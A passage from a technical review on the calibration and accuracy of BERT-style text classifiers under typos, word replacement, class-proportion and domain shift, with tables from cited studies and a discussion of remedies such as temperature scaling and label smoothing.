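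Lee and colleagues replaced 5% to 50% of the words in a conversation with synonyms that never occurred in the training data. In a separate test, they deleted more and more sentences from the beginning of the conversation.

**Class proportions.** *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses three methods: removing part of one class, giving one class a chosen share and dividing the rest evenly, or drawing all the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 100%. Iqbal and colleagues centre the draws on the training proportions π:

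q ~ Dirichlet(α × L × π)

Here L is the number of classes and q is the new set of proportions. A smaller α gives a stronger shift. In the example, each topic makes up 5% of the original data. The standard deviation of its new share is 1.5 percentage points at α = 10, 4.8 at α = 1, and 12.6 at α = 0.1. The tester then draws 2,000 saved results, with replacement, to match q.

The same α can produce a harmless mix or a damaging one, so each level needs many draws. Iqbal and colleagues compared how much the ECE of two models grew under shift. On one dataset, the difference between the models was 1.7 points over a fixed set of 50 mixes, but over 2,000 shifts it averaged no more than one point on any dataset. For two classes, an imbalance ratio such as 3:1 or 9:1 is easier to interpret, provided the tester makes each class the common one in turn.

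**New domain.** If a share w of the texts comes from the second publisher, accuracy on the mixture is

accuracy(w) = (1 − w) × accuracy on original data + w × accuracy on new data

If a model is 90% accurate on the original domain and 70% accurate on a new one, its accuracy on an even mixture of the two must be 80%, apart from sampling noise. Mean confidence, the Brier score and log loss also change linearly with the proportion of new data, so testing intermediate mixtures adds no information about these measures. ECE and AUROC can change nonlinearly. Mixtures show what a user experiences as a new source gradually replaces the original. Measuring how the degradation depends on the distance between domains requires several new domains at different distances from the original.

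A dataset may not be a single domain. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) tested how well texts cluster by dataset and found that many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own.

**Withheld classes.** *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* started with 40 news topics and moved them out of the training data ten at a time. Withholding more topics changes the classifier as well as the test, because fewer topics are easier to tell apart. The tester should therefore report accuracy on the known topics separately and withhold different topics with each seed. A cleaner alternative is to withhold ten topics throughout and vary their share of the test texts, which also needs fewer fine-tuning runs.

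### Comparing severities across types

Severities such as typos in 5% of characters and a Dirichlet α of 0.1 have no common unit. A tester can put them on one scale by measuring the drop in accuracy or the distance between the shifted and unshifted texts.

The accuracy drop measures harm directly, but it requires labels and mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new texts. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another. If a model trained on the second domain would score only 80 there, 10 of the 15 points lost come from harder texts and 5 from the move:

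source drop (90 − 75) = target drop (80 − 75) + difference in difficulty (90 − 80)

In experiments with fine-tuned models, difficulty accounted for 34% of the variation in the source drop for sentiment and 83% for natural language inference. Separating difficulty from the rest of the drop requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a second model. A new mix of classes can also make the model's probabilities wrong without changing its accuracy, and the accuracy drop won't show this. The drop is also of little use for unseen classes, because accuracy on them is always zero.

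Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no labels. It compares the vectors that the encoder produces for original and shifted texts:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are vectors of two different original texts, y and y′ are vectors of two different shifted texts, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two vectors grows. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between vectors. If the average similarity is 0.6 among original texts, 0.5 among shifted texts and 0.4 between the groups, MMD² is 0.3. If both groups come from the same distribution, MMD² is close to 0.

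The result depends on the encoder and on the choice of k. Kashyap and colleagues correlated 12 distance measures with the performance drops of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, over 130 pairs of domains, and found that no measure was best on all tasks. For recognising names in text, the correlation for MMD ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 depending on k. For sentiment, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.62, while a simple comparison of word frequencies reached 0.72.

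A third option is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The tester trains it on half of the texts from each set and measures its accuracy or AUROC on the other half. If it does no better than chance, the sets are similar in the features it uses. Rabanser and colleagues found that this method performed badly with 100 samples or fewer.

Its main weakness is that it reaches its maximum too early. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a classifier that only counted words could separate most pairs of datasets almost perfectly, although the effect on the task varied widely:

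| Training data → test data | AUROC for telling the datasets apart | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE → SNLI (inference) | 99.7 | +6.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp (sentiment) | 99.8 | +0.6 |
| Yelp → SST-2 (sentiment) | 99.8 | −9.3 |
| SNLI → RTE (inference) | 99.8 | −22.6 |

The distance between domains correlates less closely with performance loss for text than some image results suggest. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) found a rank correlation of about −0.91 between distance and accuracy on images. For text, Calderon and colleagues found that word-frequency distance had a correlation of 0.43 with the source drop for sentiment, but below 0.1 on five of their seven tasks. *UDALM* (2021) measured how well a classifier could tell domains apart using BERT's vectors, and found no correlation with accuracy on the new domain.

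Distances based only on the texts can't show whether the correct labels have changed, and they also increase under harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues detected a clear shift between photographs of the same objects taken from different angles, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, found that its own warning signal was triggered by large harmless shifts, though not by small ones, and argues that any monitor based on features has this problem.

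The distances also scale differently. When a quarter of the texts come from the new domain, MMD² is one sixteenth of its value for the new domain alone. In the same mixture, the AUROC of a dataset classifier can't exceed 62.5%, because three quarters of the "shifted" texts still come from the original domain. The accuracy drop is a sensible common scale, with the distances reported beside it. Plotting the signed gap against the accuracy drop shows which kinds of shift cause the most overconfidence for the same loss of accuracy. Unseen classes need a separate plot.

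### Controls

A test that creates shift by resampling also needs a control set resampled without shift. Drawing 2,000 texts with replacement from 2,000 yields only about 1,260 different ones, and the extra chance variation raises ECE. Iqbal and colleagues therefore draw a control set the same way at the original class proportions and measure the growth in ECE from there. When the shift is strong, this removes only part of the bias, because the shifted set repeats more texts than the control does. If one of the 20 topics makes up half of the shifted set, 1,000 draws come from just 100 articles, and the set contains only about 880 different texts. Testers should report the number of different texts in each shifted set.

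Each severity level needs the same number of texts, and preferably the same texts. The word-replacement test by Lee and colleagues had 5,481 test cases at the 5% level, 6,609 at 20% and 2,787 at 50%, so part of the difference in results between levels may reflect which conversations remained. Their sentence-deletion test avoided this problem by using the same 2,370 conversations at every level.

Samples also have to be large enough to distinguish real differences from chance. *UAT-LITE* (2026), which changes how BERT computes attention, tested robustness to typos at one severity level, with one seed and 500 texts. At an accuracy of 82%, 500 texts give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

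A test should include harmless edits of the same size, because a drop after word replacement could come from unfamiliar words or from the editing itself. Lee and colleagues repeated their test with replacements that were common in the training data. These did less damage but followed a similar trend, which the researchers attribute to replacements that often corrupted the meaning. They also found that accuracy and calibration held up on conversations that were short to begin with, so shortness alone didn't explain the effect of deleting sentences. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* used a similar control when it added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews. It added Wikipedia text to the original reviews and online comments to the shifted ones, so the two sets differed in the source of the added text but not in its length.

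**A shift with a known effect.** Afrin and Shihab tested their corrections on artificial shifts built from real data, including one that no reweighting could repair and one where reweighting had to help. A simpler check for the protocol above is to give a random 10% of the texts a wrong label. An accuracy of 90% must then fall to about 81% while mean confidence stays the same, and any other result points to a mistake in the code.

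Heavy typos can make the original label wrong, and the shift is then no longer purely covariate. At each severity level, people who haven't seen the originals should label perhaps 200 altered texts, mixed with unaltered ones to measure how often readers disagree with the original labels anyway. If agreement is clearly lower on the altered texts, the edits have removed or changed some of the meaning, and any loss of accuracy is partly due to labels that no longer fit the text.

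Model accuracy can't replace checking whether readers can still recover the label. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) altered texts until they no longer made sense, and models still gave the original answer for 67% (BERT-base) to 73% (RoBERTa-large) of them. Scoring these answers against the original labels would make the models look robust. Severity levels at which readers can no longer recover the label belong in a separate analysis, where models should have low confidence.

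## What happens to accuracy and confidence as the text gets noisier?

As typos accumulate, BERT's accuracy drops quickly, while its confidence may barely change until the text is badly damaged. The most detailed evidence comes from *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), sorting news articles into four topics (AG News), and assigning one of six emotions to an English tweet (Emotion). They then altered the test texts in four ways, at five intensities each.

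### BERT on misspelt tweets

For BERT on Emotion, they published the results at each level of typos:

| Typo level | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 0.020 | 0.019 | 95.1% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 0.096 | 93.4% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 0.215 | 89.8% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 0.284 | 80.7% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 69.4% |
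| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 0.292 | 61.3% |

The last column follows from the others. Mean confidence minus accuracy can't exceed ECE, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. It reaches this limit if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. This is probably nearly true here, because a temperature slightly above 1, which lowers every confidence, also lowered ECE at every typo level.

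If mean confidence was at the limit, the first 10% of typos lowered BERT's accuracy by 9.6 points but its confidence by only 1.7, so a user who watched only the confidence would hardly have noticed. Between 20% and 30% typos, accuracy fell by 16.2 points and confidence by 9.1, so the warning came late and still understated the loss. At 10% typos, the increase in ECE was 82% of the loss in accuracy, which is almost as bad as if confidence had never changed. At 50% typos, it was 45%.

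ECE peaks at 40% typos and then dips, although accuracy keeps falling. ECE here measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, which both fall as typos increase. Accuracy falls first and then levels off, since even uniform guessing among six classes is right 17% of the time. Confidence starts to fall later and is still dropping after the decline in accuracy has slowed. From 40% to 50% typos, accuracy fell by 6.1 points and confidence by about 8.1, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random with 17% confidence has an ECE of 0. With 4,000 test tweets, the dip is only about twice its standard error, so it is less certain than the rise before it.

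ECE can also fall when a model starts out underconfident, because its accuracy at first drops toward its confidence. For example, in *Beyond Overconfidence*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, newer models had a lower ECE under stronger shift even though they made more errors. In either case, a falling ECE is not evidence of recovery.

Some of the lost accuracy at the highest noise levels may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues' example is a 16-word tweet about growing confidence in looking after a baby. One word has a typo at the 10% level, and six do at 30%. The 50% version damages the same six words further, and "confident" becomes "clonDdiet". Readers who can't work out that word may not be able to identify the tweet's emotion either.

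### Other tasks and other kinds of noise

The three other kinds of noise changed whole words. One replaced words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Another substituted words with similar vectors, turning "snap out of it" into "snapshot out of it". The third, EDA ("easy data augmentation"), mixed simple edits such as inserting and replacing words. Accuracy fell as any kind of noise intensified. On Emotion, typos lowered BERT's accuracy the most and EDA lowered it the least.

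This ranking agrees with earlier work. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which misspellings hurt BERT much more than adding or removing entire words did. A likely reason is that a replacement word is usually still one that appeared in the encoder's training data. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) points out that a typo can change how the tokenizer splits a familiar word. The encoder then has to process fragments that rarely appeared together in training.

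Calibration error differed little between BERT and RoBERTa but varied widely by task. Averaged over all noise types and levels, ECE was about 0.08 on AG News, 0.13 on QNLI and 0.22 to 0.24 on Emotion. Emotion may have fared worst because a tweet's emotion can depend on a single word, whereas a news article usually contains many words that reveal its topic. Training data may also have played a part, since the emotion classifiers had 12,000 examples and the others had roughly 100,000 per task.

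### Replaced words and missing context

In the dialogue test by Lee and colleagues, BERT chose each reply from ten candidates. The table sets their replacements with unknown words beside the control with known ones:

| Words replaced | Accuracy, unknown words | ECE, unknown words | Same, after temperature scaling | Accuracy, known words | ECE, known words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 0.035 | 0.009 | 89.5% | 0.035 |
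| 10% | 85.9% | 0.041 | 0.010 | 86.8% | 0.037 |
| 20% | 79.0% | 0.072 | 0.018 | 81.4% | 0.060 |
| 30% | 68.8% | 0.115 | 0.039 | 72.0% | 0.100 |
| 40% | 54.4% | 0.198 | 0.111 | 60.3% | 0.165 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.259 | 0.156 | 50.5% | 0.213 |

Accuracy falls by 45.4 points when 50% of the words are replaced with unknown words, and by 39.0 points when they are replaced with known ones. The drop with known words is 86% as large, so unfamiliar vocabulary explains only a small part of the loss. ECE rises across the whole noise range here, perhaps because accuracy stays far above the 10% that guessing would give.

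For a similar loss of accuracy, replacing words caused less overconfidence than the typos in tweets. Replacing 20% of the words lowered accuracy by 10.5 points and raised ECE by 0.037. Typos at the 10% level lowered accuracy on Emotion by 9.6 points and raised ECE by 0.079. The tasks differ as well as the type of noise, so the comparison doesn't prove that typos inherently cause more overconfidence.

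Accuracy also depends on which words change. Lee and colleagues ranked the words in each conversation by how much attention BERT gave them, and replaced one fifth of them at a time. Accuracy was 87.0% when they replaced the fifth with the least attention and 80.3% when they replaced the fifth with the most, though a severity scale that counts edits would rate the two changes the same.

Deleting context did less harm. In conversations with six earlier turns, removing the first three lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 85.2% and raised ECE from 0.033 to 0.057. With only the last turn left, accuracy was 74.2% and ECE was 0.093. The latest turns evidently contain most of the information needed to choose a reply.

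### Why temperature scaling helped in one study and not in the other

Lee and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.072 to 0.018 with 20% of words replaced, and from 0.259 to 0.156 with 50% replaced. It made almost no difference for BERT on misspelt tweets.

The temperatures fitted by Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation. Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence that it finds on clean held-out text. If a model is already well calibrated there, the fitted temperature is close to 1 and changes nothing, however overconfident the model becomes on noisy text. If the model is overconfident on clean text, the temperature is above 1, and the softer probabilities also happen to suit the noisy text better. The table lists the six combinations of model and task by fitted temperature, with ECE averaged over all the noise:

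| Model and task | Fitted temperature | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Temperature after the entropy repair | ECE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Emotion | 1.03 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 2.69 | 0.076 |
| RoBERTa, Emotion | 1.17 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 2.98 | 0.068 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 1.46 | 0.080 | 0.051 | 2.14 | 0.032 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 1.47 | 0.135 | 0.089 | 3.20 | 0.035 |
| BERT, QNLI | 1.52 | 0.133 | 0.079 | 3.51 | 0.040 |
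| BERT, AG News | 1.71 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 2.53 | 0.029 |

ECE fell by 2% with a temperature of 1.03 and by 41% with one of 1.52. Those temperatures would lower the 86.7% confidence on the film review from the first section to 85.9% and 74.6%, respectively. Emotion had the smallest percentage reductions in ECE, but not just because it had more error to remove, since its absolute reductions were also the smallest. The dialogue model fits the pattern too, because it was miscalibrated on clean text, where scaling cut its ECE from 0.035 to 0.009.

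This explanation rests on only three tasks, but later work also supports it. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for six generative models on clean French text and applied them to text with typos or missing accents and apostrophes. ECE fell for every model, and by far the most for those that were badly calibrated on clean text. However, the edits lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so this was a mild test.

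By the same reasoning, temperature scaling should worsen calibration on noisy inputs when a model is underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, so scaling raises confidence on noisy inputs when it should be lower. This may have happened to an image model in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), whose worst calibration error under perturbation rose from 0.262 to 0.306 after standard temperature scaling.

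### A temperature that rises with the noise

Zhang and colleagues propose raising the temperature as the predictions become less certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 when one class has 100% and largest when all classes are equally likely:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

d = average over texts of (H(noisy) − H(clean)) / H(clean)

T(noisy) = (1 + d) × T(clean)

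If entropy rises by 100% on average, d is 1 and the temperature doubles. For BERT on Emotion, the average temperature rose from 1.03 to 2.69, which implies that d was about 1.6. Confidence on the film review would drop to 59% at that temperature.

The repair lowered average ECE from 0.1485 to 0.0464 across both encoders, all three tasks and all the noise. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.1174 and Monte Carlo dropout to 0.1305. Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the scaled probabilities with the raw ones and with equal probabilities for all classes, was the best of the three alternatives at 0.0959. On Emotion, the repair did about as well as ensemble temperature scaling at the mildest noise intensity and much better at the other four. A second version of the repair uses the maximum mean discrepancy between the clean and noisy outputs as d. Its average ECE was higher than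 the entropy version's, at 0.0758, but it did better on QNLI.

The repair needs no labels for the noisy texts, but the formula requires the clean original of each one, which is available only in an experiment. In ordinary use, a user would have to compare the average entropy of incoming texts with that of held-out clean texts, which gives a different number.

A rise in entropy doesn't always mean that the temperature should be raised. If a well-calibrated classifier receives more ambiguous reviews and correctly lowers its confidence, entropy rises. The method then lowers the classifier's confidence further, making it underconfident. The method also can't respond to errors that leave entropy unchanged. It worked in these experiments because entropy rose with the noise, but not enough to match the loss of accuracy.

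### Why good average calibration can disappear

Calibration can fail under covariate shift even if no label changes and the classifier treats every text exactly as before. Suppose that a classifier gives a confidence of 80% to two groups of texts. It is right on 95% of the cleanly written ones and on 65% of the misspelt ones. If w is the share of clean texts, then

accuracy = 0.95w + 0.65(1 − w)

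In an even mixture of clean and noisy texts, accuracy is 80% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If 10% of the texts are clean, accuracy is 68% and the classifier is overconfident by 12 points. If 90% are clean, accuracy is 92% and it is underconfident by 12 points. Temperature scaling can't fix this in a two-class task, because texts with the same confidence before scaling have the same confidence after it. It can match average confidence to the accuracy of one mixture, but accuracy changes with the share of clean texts.

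A model that output the exact P(Y | X) would assign the groups confidences of 95% and 65%. Its accuracy would still fall to 68% in the second mixture, but its mean confidence would also fall to 68%, so it would remain calibrated.

Yu and colleagues observed such a split in Qwen3-14B, a generative model. When its confidence was near 46%, the model was right on 50.9% of the original texts and 33.6% of the heavily altered ones. Its ECE over all answers hardly changed, from 0.065 to 0.060, so ECE alone would not have shown this drop in accuracy.

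With newer encoders, underconfidence on one group of questions can also offset overconfidence on another. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of possible answers and gives each answer a probability. Its English version uses ModernBERT-large, a recent BERT-style encoder. On 681 questions with three to five options, Laya had a mean confidence of 63.3% and was right on 68.7%. On 270 questions with twelve options, it had a mean confidence of 94.7% and was right on 72.2%. Over both groups together, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2.5 points. If the group sizes had been reversed and each group's confidence and accuracy had stayed the same, the difference would have been 14.6 points.

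This argument can't fully explain the typo experiments. It implies that accuracy can fall no lower than it already is on the worst group of clean tweets, but few clean tweets are as garbled as "clonDdiet". Clean test data are therefore almost no help in predicting accuracy on heavily noisy text.

### Noise tests on newer encoders

Recent tests show that newer encoders are still vulnerable to noisy text. Khan and Misri altered texts in six ways, including typos at two rates, truncation and upper case. Upper case did the most harm. Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its ECE, averaged over the question groups, rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Upper case leaves every word readable and the labels clearly still applied, so the loss can't be due to missing information, as it could be with heavy typos. The texts were synthetic and a language model had labelled them, so the exact figures may not carry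 over to real messages.

They also fitted a correction on clean text that replaced each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. On upper-case text, it lowered ECE from 0.260 to 0.169. A correction fitted on the upper-case text itself lowered ECE to 0.116, so the clean-text correction achieved 63% of the possible improvement. A fine-tuned version of the model had an ECE of only 0.056 on clean text and 0.202 on upper-case text. The clean-text correction lowered the upper-case ECE to 0.160, which was 38% of the possible improvement. As with the temperatures above, correcting on clean text helped the worse-calibrated model more.

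Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested a multilingual version of Laya, built on the encoder mmBERT-base, on short requests to a voice assistant. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on Portuguese requests was 97.3% on clean text, 94.4% with typos in 10% of the words, and 93.0% with typos in 20% of the words combined with swapped words, missing accents and no punctuation or capitals. Small losses like these can matter a great deal in selective prediction, where a model's answer is accepted only if its confidence is high enough. Brom chose confidence thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right. Under typos or combined noise, the thresholds missed this target in 11 of 12 conditions, and in those 11 they missed it in at least 95% of repeated trials.

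High confidence also gave little protection against deliberately chosen typos. When Brom searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, a single typo changed the answer in 27.5% of them. Among all the answers changed by one or more typos, the median confidence before the typos were added was 99.99%.

On Bangla news, encoders were more sensitive to noise than generative models. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested both on event detection with spelling noise and speech recognition errors. The large version of BanglaBERT had the best score on clean text, a macro F1 of 68.9 (a score that accounts for missed events and false alarms, averaged over classes), but lost 14.6 points under noise. Adding noisy examples to the training data considerably narrowed the gap between the encoders and the generative models.

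Brom obtained a smaller gain from the same remedy. Adding random noise to half of the training examples raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese requests from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Accuracy on clean requests did not measurably fall.

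## What happens when the model is moved to another domain?

A move to another domain can wreck a model's calibration while hardly touching its accuracy. The basic measurements come from Desai and Durrett, who in 2020 fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset for each of three tasks and tested them on a second dataset for the same task:

- **Natural language inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It trains on SNLI and moves to MNLI, which has similar sentence pairs from several other genres.
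- **Paraphrase detection.** The model decides whether two texts mean the same. It trains on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and moves to pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- **Commonsense reasoning.** The model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. It trains on SWAG and moves to HellaSWAG, an adversarial dataset whose questions exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models.

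Desai and Durrett averaged their results over five fine-tuning runs with different random starts. They also tested two older networks that were not pretrained as language models: Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 weights, and ESIM, with 4 million.

| Training data → new data | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 90.0% → 73.5% | 0.025 → 0.070 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% → 78.8% | 0.019 → 0.036 |
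| | ESIM | 88.3% → 60.9% | 0.013 → 0.128 |
| | DA | 84.6% → 57.1% | 0.010 → 0.088 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 90.3% → 87.6% | 0.027 → 0.085 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% → 86.7% | 0.023 → 0.096 |
| | ESIM | 87.8% → 84.0% | 0.037 → 0.084 |
| | DA | 85.9% → 83.4% | 0.034 → 0.098 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.4% → 34.5% | 0.025 → 0.126 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% → 41.7% | 0.018 → 0.119 |
| | ESIM | 52.1% → 32.1% | 0.070 → 0.196 |
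| | DA | 46.8% → 32.5% | 0.060 → 0.404 |

Every model became less accurate and less well calibrated in every new domain, but the size of one loss relative to the other varied widely. BERT lost less than 3 points of accuracy on tweets, while its ECE tripled. On HellaSWAG, its accuracy fell by 45 points, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and its ECE rose fivefold. Its ECE rose by about 0.022 per point of accuracy lost on tweets, compared with about 0.003 on MNLI and 0.002 on HellaSWAG.

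The two pretrained models usually stayed better calibrated than the older networks after a move, but not on tweets, where all four models had an ECE between 0.084 and 0.098. Good calibration on the original data did not reliably predict good calibration on new data. DA had the lowest ECE on SNLI, but its ECE reached 0.404 on HellaSWAG. Its accuracy there was 32.5%, so it almost certainly became more confident even though it got most of the questions wrong. BERT, by contrast, became less confident on HellaSWAG. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so BERT's must have fallen from at least 76.9% on its original data to at most 47.1%.

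### How ECE can grow by more than accuracy falls

If a calibrated model stays equally confident on a new domain, its overconfidence grows by the amount its accuracy falls. BERT's ECE rose by more than twice its drop in accuracy between Quora and tweets. Its mean confidence on Quora was at most 93.0%, which would have exceeded its accuracy on tweets by only about 5 points, well short of its ECE there of 0.085 (8.5 points). So either BERT became more confident on tweets, or it was overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others.

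A made-up classifier shows how the first case can arise. On the original data, it is perfectly calibrated and gives 70% of the pairs 99% confidence and the rest 70% confidence, so its accuracy is 90.3%. In the new domain, more pairs look clear-cut, so it gives 90% of all pairs 99% confidence, but only 91% of these answers are right. Of the answers with 70% confidence, 60% are right. Accuracy falls 2.4 points to 87.9%, while mean confidence rises from 90.3% to 96.1% and ECE from 0 to 0.082. These figures are close to BERT's.

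One possible reason for confident errors on tweets is that the two datasets define a paraphrase differently. Quora question pairs are labeled by whether they mean the same thing, while TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a web link, even though two people can link to the same article and write quite different things about it. The same pair of texts can therefore have a different correct label in each dataset, and a model cannot detect this from the tweets alone.

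### Which domain is further away?

BERT loses the least accuracy on the Twitter pair and the second least on MNLI, but the two swap places when the pairs are ranked by the rise in ECE. A tester who used accuracy to decide which domains needed a closer look would have left Twitter until last.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the model. BERT, ESIM and DA all had between 32% and 35% accuracy on HellaSWAG, but their ECEs were 0.126, 0.196 and 0.404. Comparisons between the dataset pairs are rough because the tasks differ. A two-class model's confidence can't fall below 50%, whereas confidence can fall to 25% for a model choosing among four continuations, so that model can stay calibrated even when its accuracy is close to chance.

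HellaSWAG's place at the top of the ECE ranking is also less secure than it looks in the table. Desai and Durrett split each development set into two halves, tested on one, and published results for the other in an appendix. On the appendix half of HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was only 0.022, the lowest of the three moves, and RoBERTa's was 0.057. RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.0% on one half and 41.7% on the other. Each half has 5,021 questions, so chance would produce a difference of only a point or two. Either the halves had different contents or the runs behind the two tables differed. BERT's ECE was steadier across the halves for the other two moves (0.082 on MNLI and 0.113 on tweets in the appendix), and the Twitter pair again had a high ECE despite a small loss of accuracy.

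### Temperatures fitted in the original domain

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on held-out examples from each original dataset and applied it to the new one. They also calculated the temperature that would have suited the new data.

| Move | Model | Fitted temperature | Temperature the new data needed | ECE on new data, raw | ECE on new data, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To MNLI | BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
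| | RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| To TwitterPPDB | BERT | 1.34 | 2.91 | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.39 | 2.79 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| To HellaSWAG | BERT | 0.99 | 3.61 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.10 | 2.77 | 0.119 | 0.112 |

On MNLI, the fitted temperature was nearly high enough and removed about half of the calibration error or more. On tweets, it was far too low. BERT's fitted temperature was 1.34, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 97% in a two-class task, but the best temperature for the tweets was 2.91, which lowers it to 83%. On HellaSWAG, BERT's fitted temperature was slightly below 1, so scaling made its overconfidence a little worse.

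Desai and Durrett suggest that the temperature needed to calibrate a model may be closely related to the degree of shift. However, the temperature doesn't track the loss of accuracy. RoBERTa needed almost the same temperature for tweets as for HellaSWAG, even though its accuracy fell by 4 points on tweets and 41 points on HellaSWAG.

A correction fitted on one dataset carries over to another when the two datasets require similar corrections. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found this for the confidence that generative models express in words. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, a correction fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, lowered ECE by 0.149, compared with 0.137 for one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself and only 0.066 for one fitted on the exam questions of MMLU. In tests on images, Hekler (2025) found that corrections made after training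 helped less as the shift grew, and did harm in extreme cases.

### Label smoothing

The other remedy that Desai and Durrett tried changes the training instead. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for pushing the probability of the correct class towards 100%. Label smoothing sets a lower target. With K classes, the loss for one text is

loss = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for class k, and the target qₖ is 1 − α for the correct class and α/(K − 1) for each of the others. Desai and Durrett used α = 0.1, so with three classes the targets are 90%, 5% and 5%. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets. At 90% for the correct class it is 0.39, and at 99%, with 0.5% for each of the others, it is 0.54. Driving the raw scores further apart therefore gains nothing once the correct class leads the others by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

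| Move | Model | ECE on original data, ordinary → smoothed | ECE on new data, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 0.025 → 0.071 | 0.070 → 0.037 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.019 → 0.064 | 0.036 → 0.045 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 0.027 → 0.063 | 0.085 → 0.063 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.023 → 0.061 | 0.096 → 0.089 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 0.025 → 0.100 | 0.126 → 0.057 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.018 → 0.088 | 0.119 → 0.021 |

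The best result from label smoothing was RoBERTa's on HellaSWAG, where ECE fell from 0.119 to 0.021, but on SWAG it rose from 0.018 to 0.088. Averaged over the three tasks, smoothing lowered RoBERTa's ECE on new data by 0.032 and raised it on original data by 0.051. Smoothing lowers confidence on all texts, including familiar ones where confidence was already about right, so it helps only if most of the texts will come from a harder domain. Applying temperature scaling to the smoothed models raised their ECE on the original data in all six cases.

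The gain on HellaSWAG also comes from the half of the data on which ordinary training did badly. On the other half, RoBERTa's ECE was 0.057 and BERT's was 0.022, so there was much less room for improvement.

Smoothing does little to improve accuracy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, tested it on 20 datasets, mostly with T5-base, a model that combines an encoder with a text generator. On 16 of the 20, the score changed by less than 1.2 points, and the largest change was a loss of 3.6 points.

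### Choosing domain pairs that are hard enough

Yuan and colleagues argue that many earlier studies used shifts too mild to test robustness properly. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one original dataset and three new ones. The new datasets must differ clearly from the original and be challenging for a model trained on it.

The two requirements are separate because similar texts can still be hard. By the similarity measure that Yuan and colleagues used, Amazon reviews were closer to DynaSent, a collection of sentences for testing sentiment, than to film reviews from IMDb (57 versus 37). Yet a model trained on the Amazon reviews classified 47% of DynaSent correctly and 93% of IMDb. A tester who used similarity to choose a distant domain would have picked the film reviews and concluded that the model was robust.

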